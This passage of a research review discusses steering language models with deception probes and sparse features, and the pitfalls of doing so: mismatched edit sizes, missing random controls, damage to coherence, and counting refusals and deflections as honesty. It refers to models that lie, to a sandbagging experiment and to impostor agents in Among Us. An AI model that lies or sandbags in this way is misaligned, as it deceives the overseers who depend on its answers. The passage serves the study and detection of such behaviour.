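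Researchers can easily misjudge the size of an edit when they steer several features together. Adding three perpendicular directions, each at strength c, produces a vector of length about 1.73c, so a group of features may seem more powerful than one only because the total edit is larger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found this in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering three features by −10 made 20.8 percent of answers to unrelated questions degenerate, while steering one feature by −10 had no such effect. When they raised the single feature's strength to match the group's total, 12.5 percent of its answers became degenerate, and the difference was no longer clear.

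Random directions of the same size caused no degeneration in that test, so the content of the features mattered too. In Qwen, however, a random push as large as the feature edits reduced the variety of words to about two thirds of normal. Without results for random directions, we can't tell whether the deception feature in the sandbagging experiment recovered any knowledge or simply disrupted the sandbagging. Several randomly chosen features with similar activity levels would provide a second comparison, since one or two hand-picked "unrelated" features may affect the task.

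Researchers also need to check that steered text is still coherent, and automatic checks can miss serious damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen's disclaimer feature by +500, a standard test for loops and very short answers flagged none of the responses. But only 12 of the 96 responses were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 before steering. Measuring the text's probability under the unsteered model doesn't solve the problem, because repetitive text gets a high probability and a real change of style lowers it.

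Then there is the question of what counts as honesty. Suppose that a model usually lies in answer to a set of 100 questions, and that researchers try two ways of steering it. These numbers are invented:

| Response | No steering | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| True answer | 15 | 65 | 17 |
| Refusal | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Change of subject | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 0 | 10 |

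Both edits reduce lies by 50 percentage points, but only edit A makes the model more honest. A researcher who counted only lies would miss this difference. One who counted every response without the true answer as deceptive, as Lim and colleagues did with the hidden string, would conclude that edit B had almost no effect. Reporting all five outcomes avoids both mistakes.

The same edit should also leave honest answers unchanged. In Among Us, researchers could steer the crewmates as well as the impostors. If crewmates started confessing to murders they had not committed, the edit would be promoting confession rather than honesty. Testing unrelated behaviour would also help. *SteeringSafety* (2025) applied several methods, including difference-of-means steering, to three small open-weight models and found side effects with all of them. For example, steering to change how much a model hallucinates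 unpredictably shifted its political views. A feature and a probe direction might reduce lying equally but have very different side effects.

### The comparisons made on a single model

Some experiments have edited a probe direction and sparse features in the same model, but none has compared a fully trained deception probe with a feature labelled deception.

| Model | Probe direction | Sparse features | Main obstacle to a comparison |
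|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Secrecy, from one or two examples per side | A secrecy feature | The probe had very little training data |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truth of a statement | Features chosen by alignment and effect, not by label | It is a truth probe, and the edits were ablations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Evaluation awareness | Features chosen by label, some for deception | Layers, strengths and concepts all differ |

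The Gemma experiment comes closest to a proper causal comparison, because the probe and the features are from the same layer and the researchers measured how often each edit changed the model's answers. Of the three experiments, only the Llama one has both a probe trained on a full dataset for a safety-related concept and features whose labels mention deception or misrepresentation. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had deception probes and deception features that both worked as detectors, but the probes were in one model and the features in another. Bajwa and Poesio had only probes, and Lim and colleagues had only features.

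Researchers could make the missing comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with existing tools. Bajwa and Poesio have released their code and data, and from layer 11 to layer 20 their probes almost perfectly detect the kind of deception they were trained on. Goodfire's dictionary for the chat version of the same model is at layer 19, so researchers could train a probe at that layer and compare it with the dictionary's deception features. They would steer with each at several matched strengths, on the same lying and honest scenarios, and record whether the same individual answers changed. They could also compute the causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues define for pairs of features.

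A weak effect for both at layer 19 would be hard to interpret, though. Bajwa and Poesio steered layers 11 to 15 because the model's judgement of deception responded most strongly there. By layer 19, the model may have largely settled what to say while still representing whether a statement is deceptive. Llama Scope has dictionaries for the earlier layers, but they were trained on the base model's activations, so the features might fit the chat model less well.
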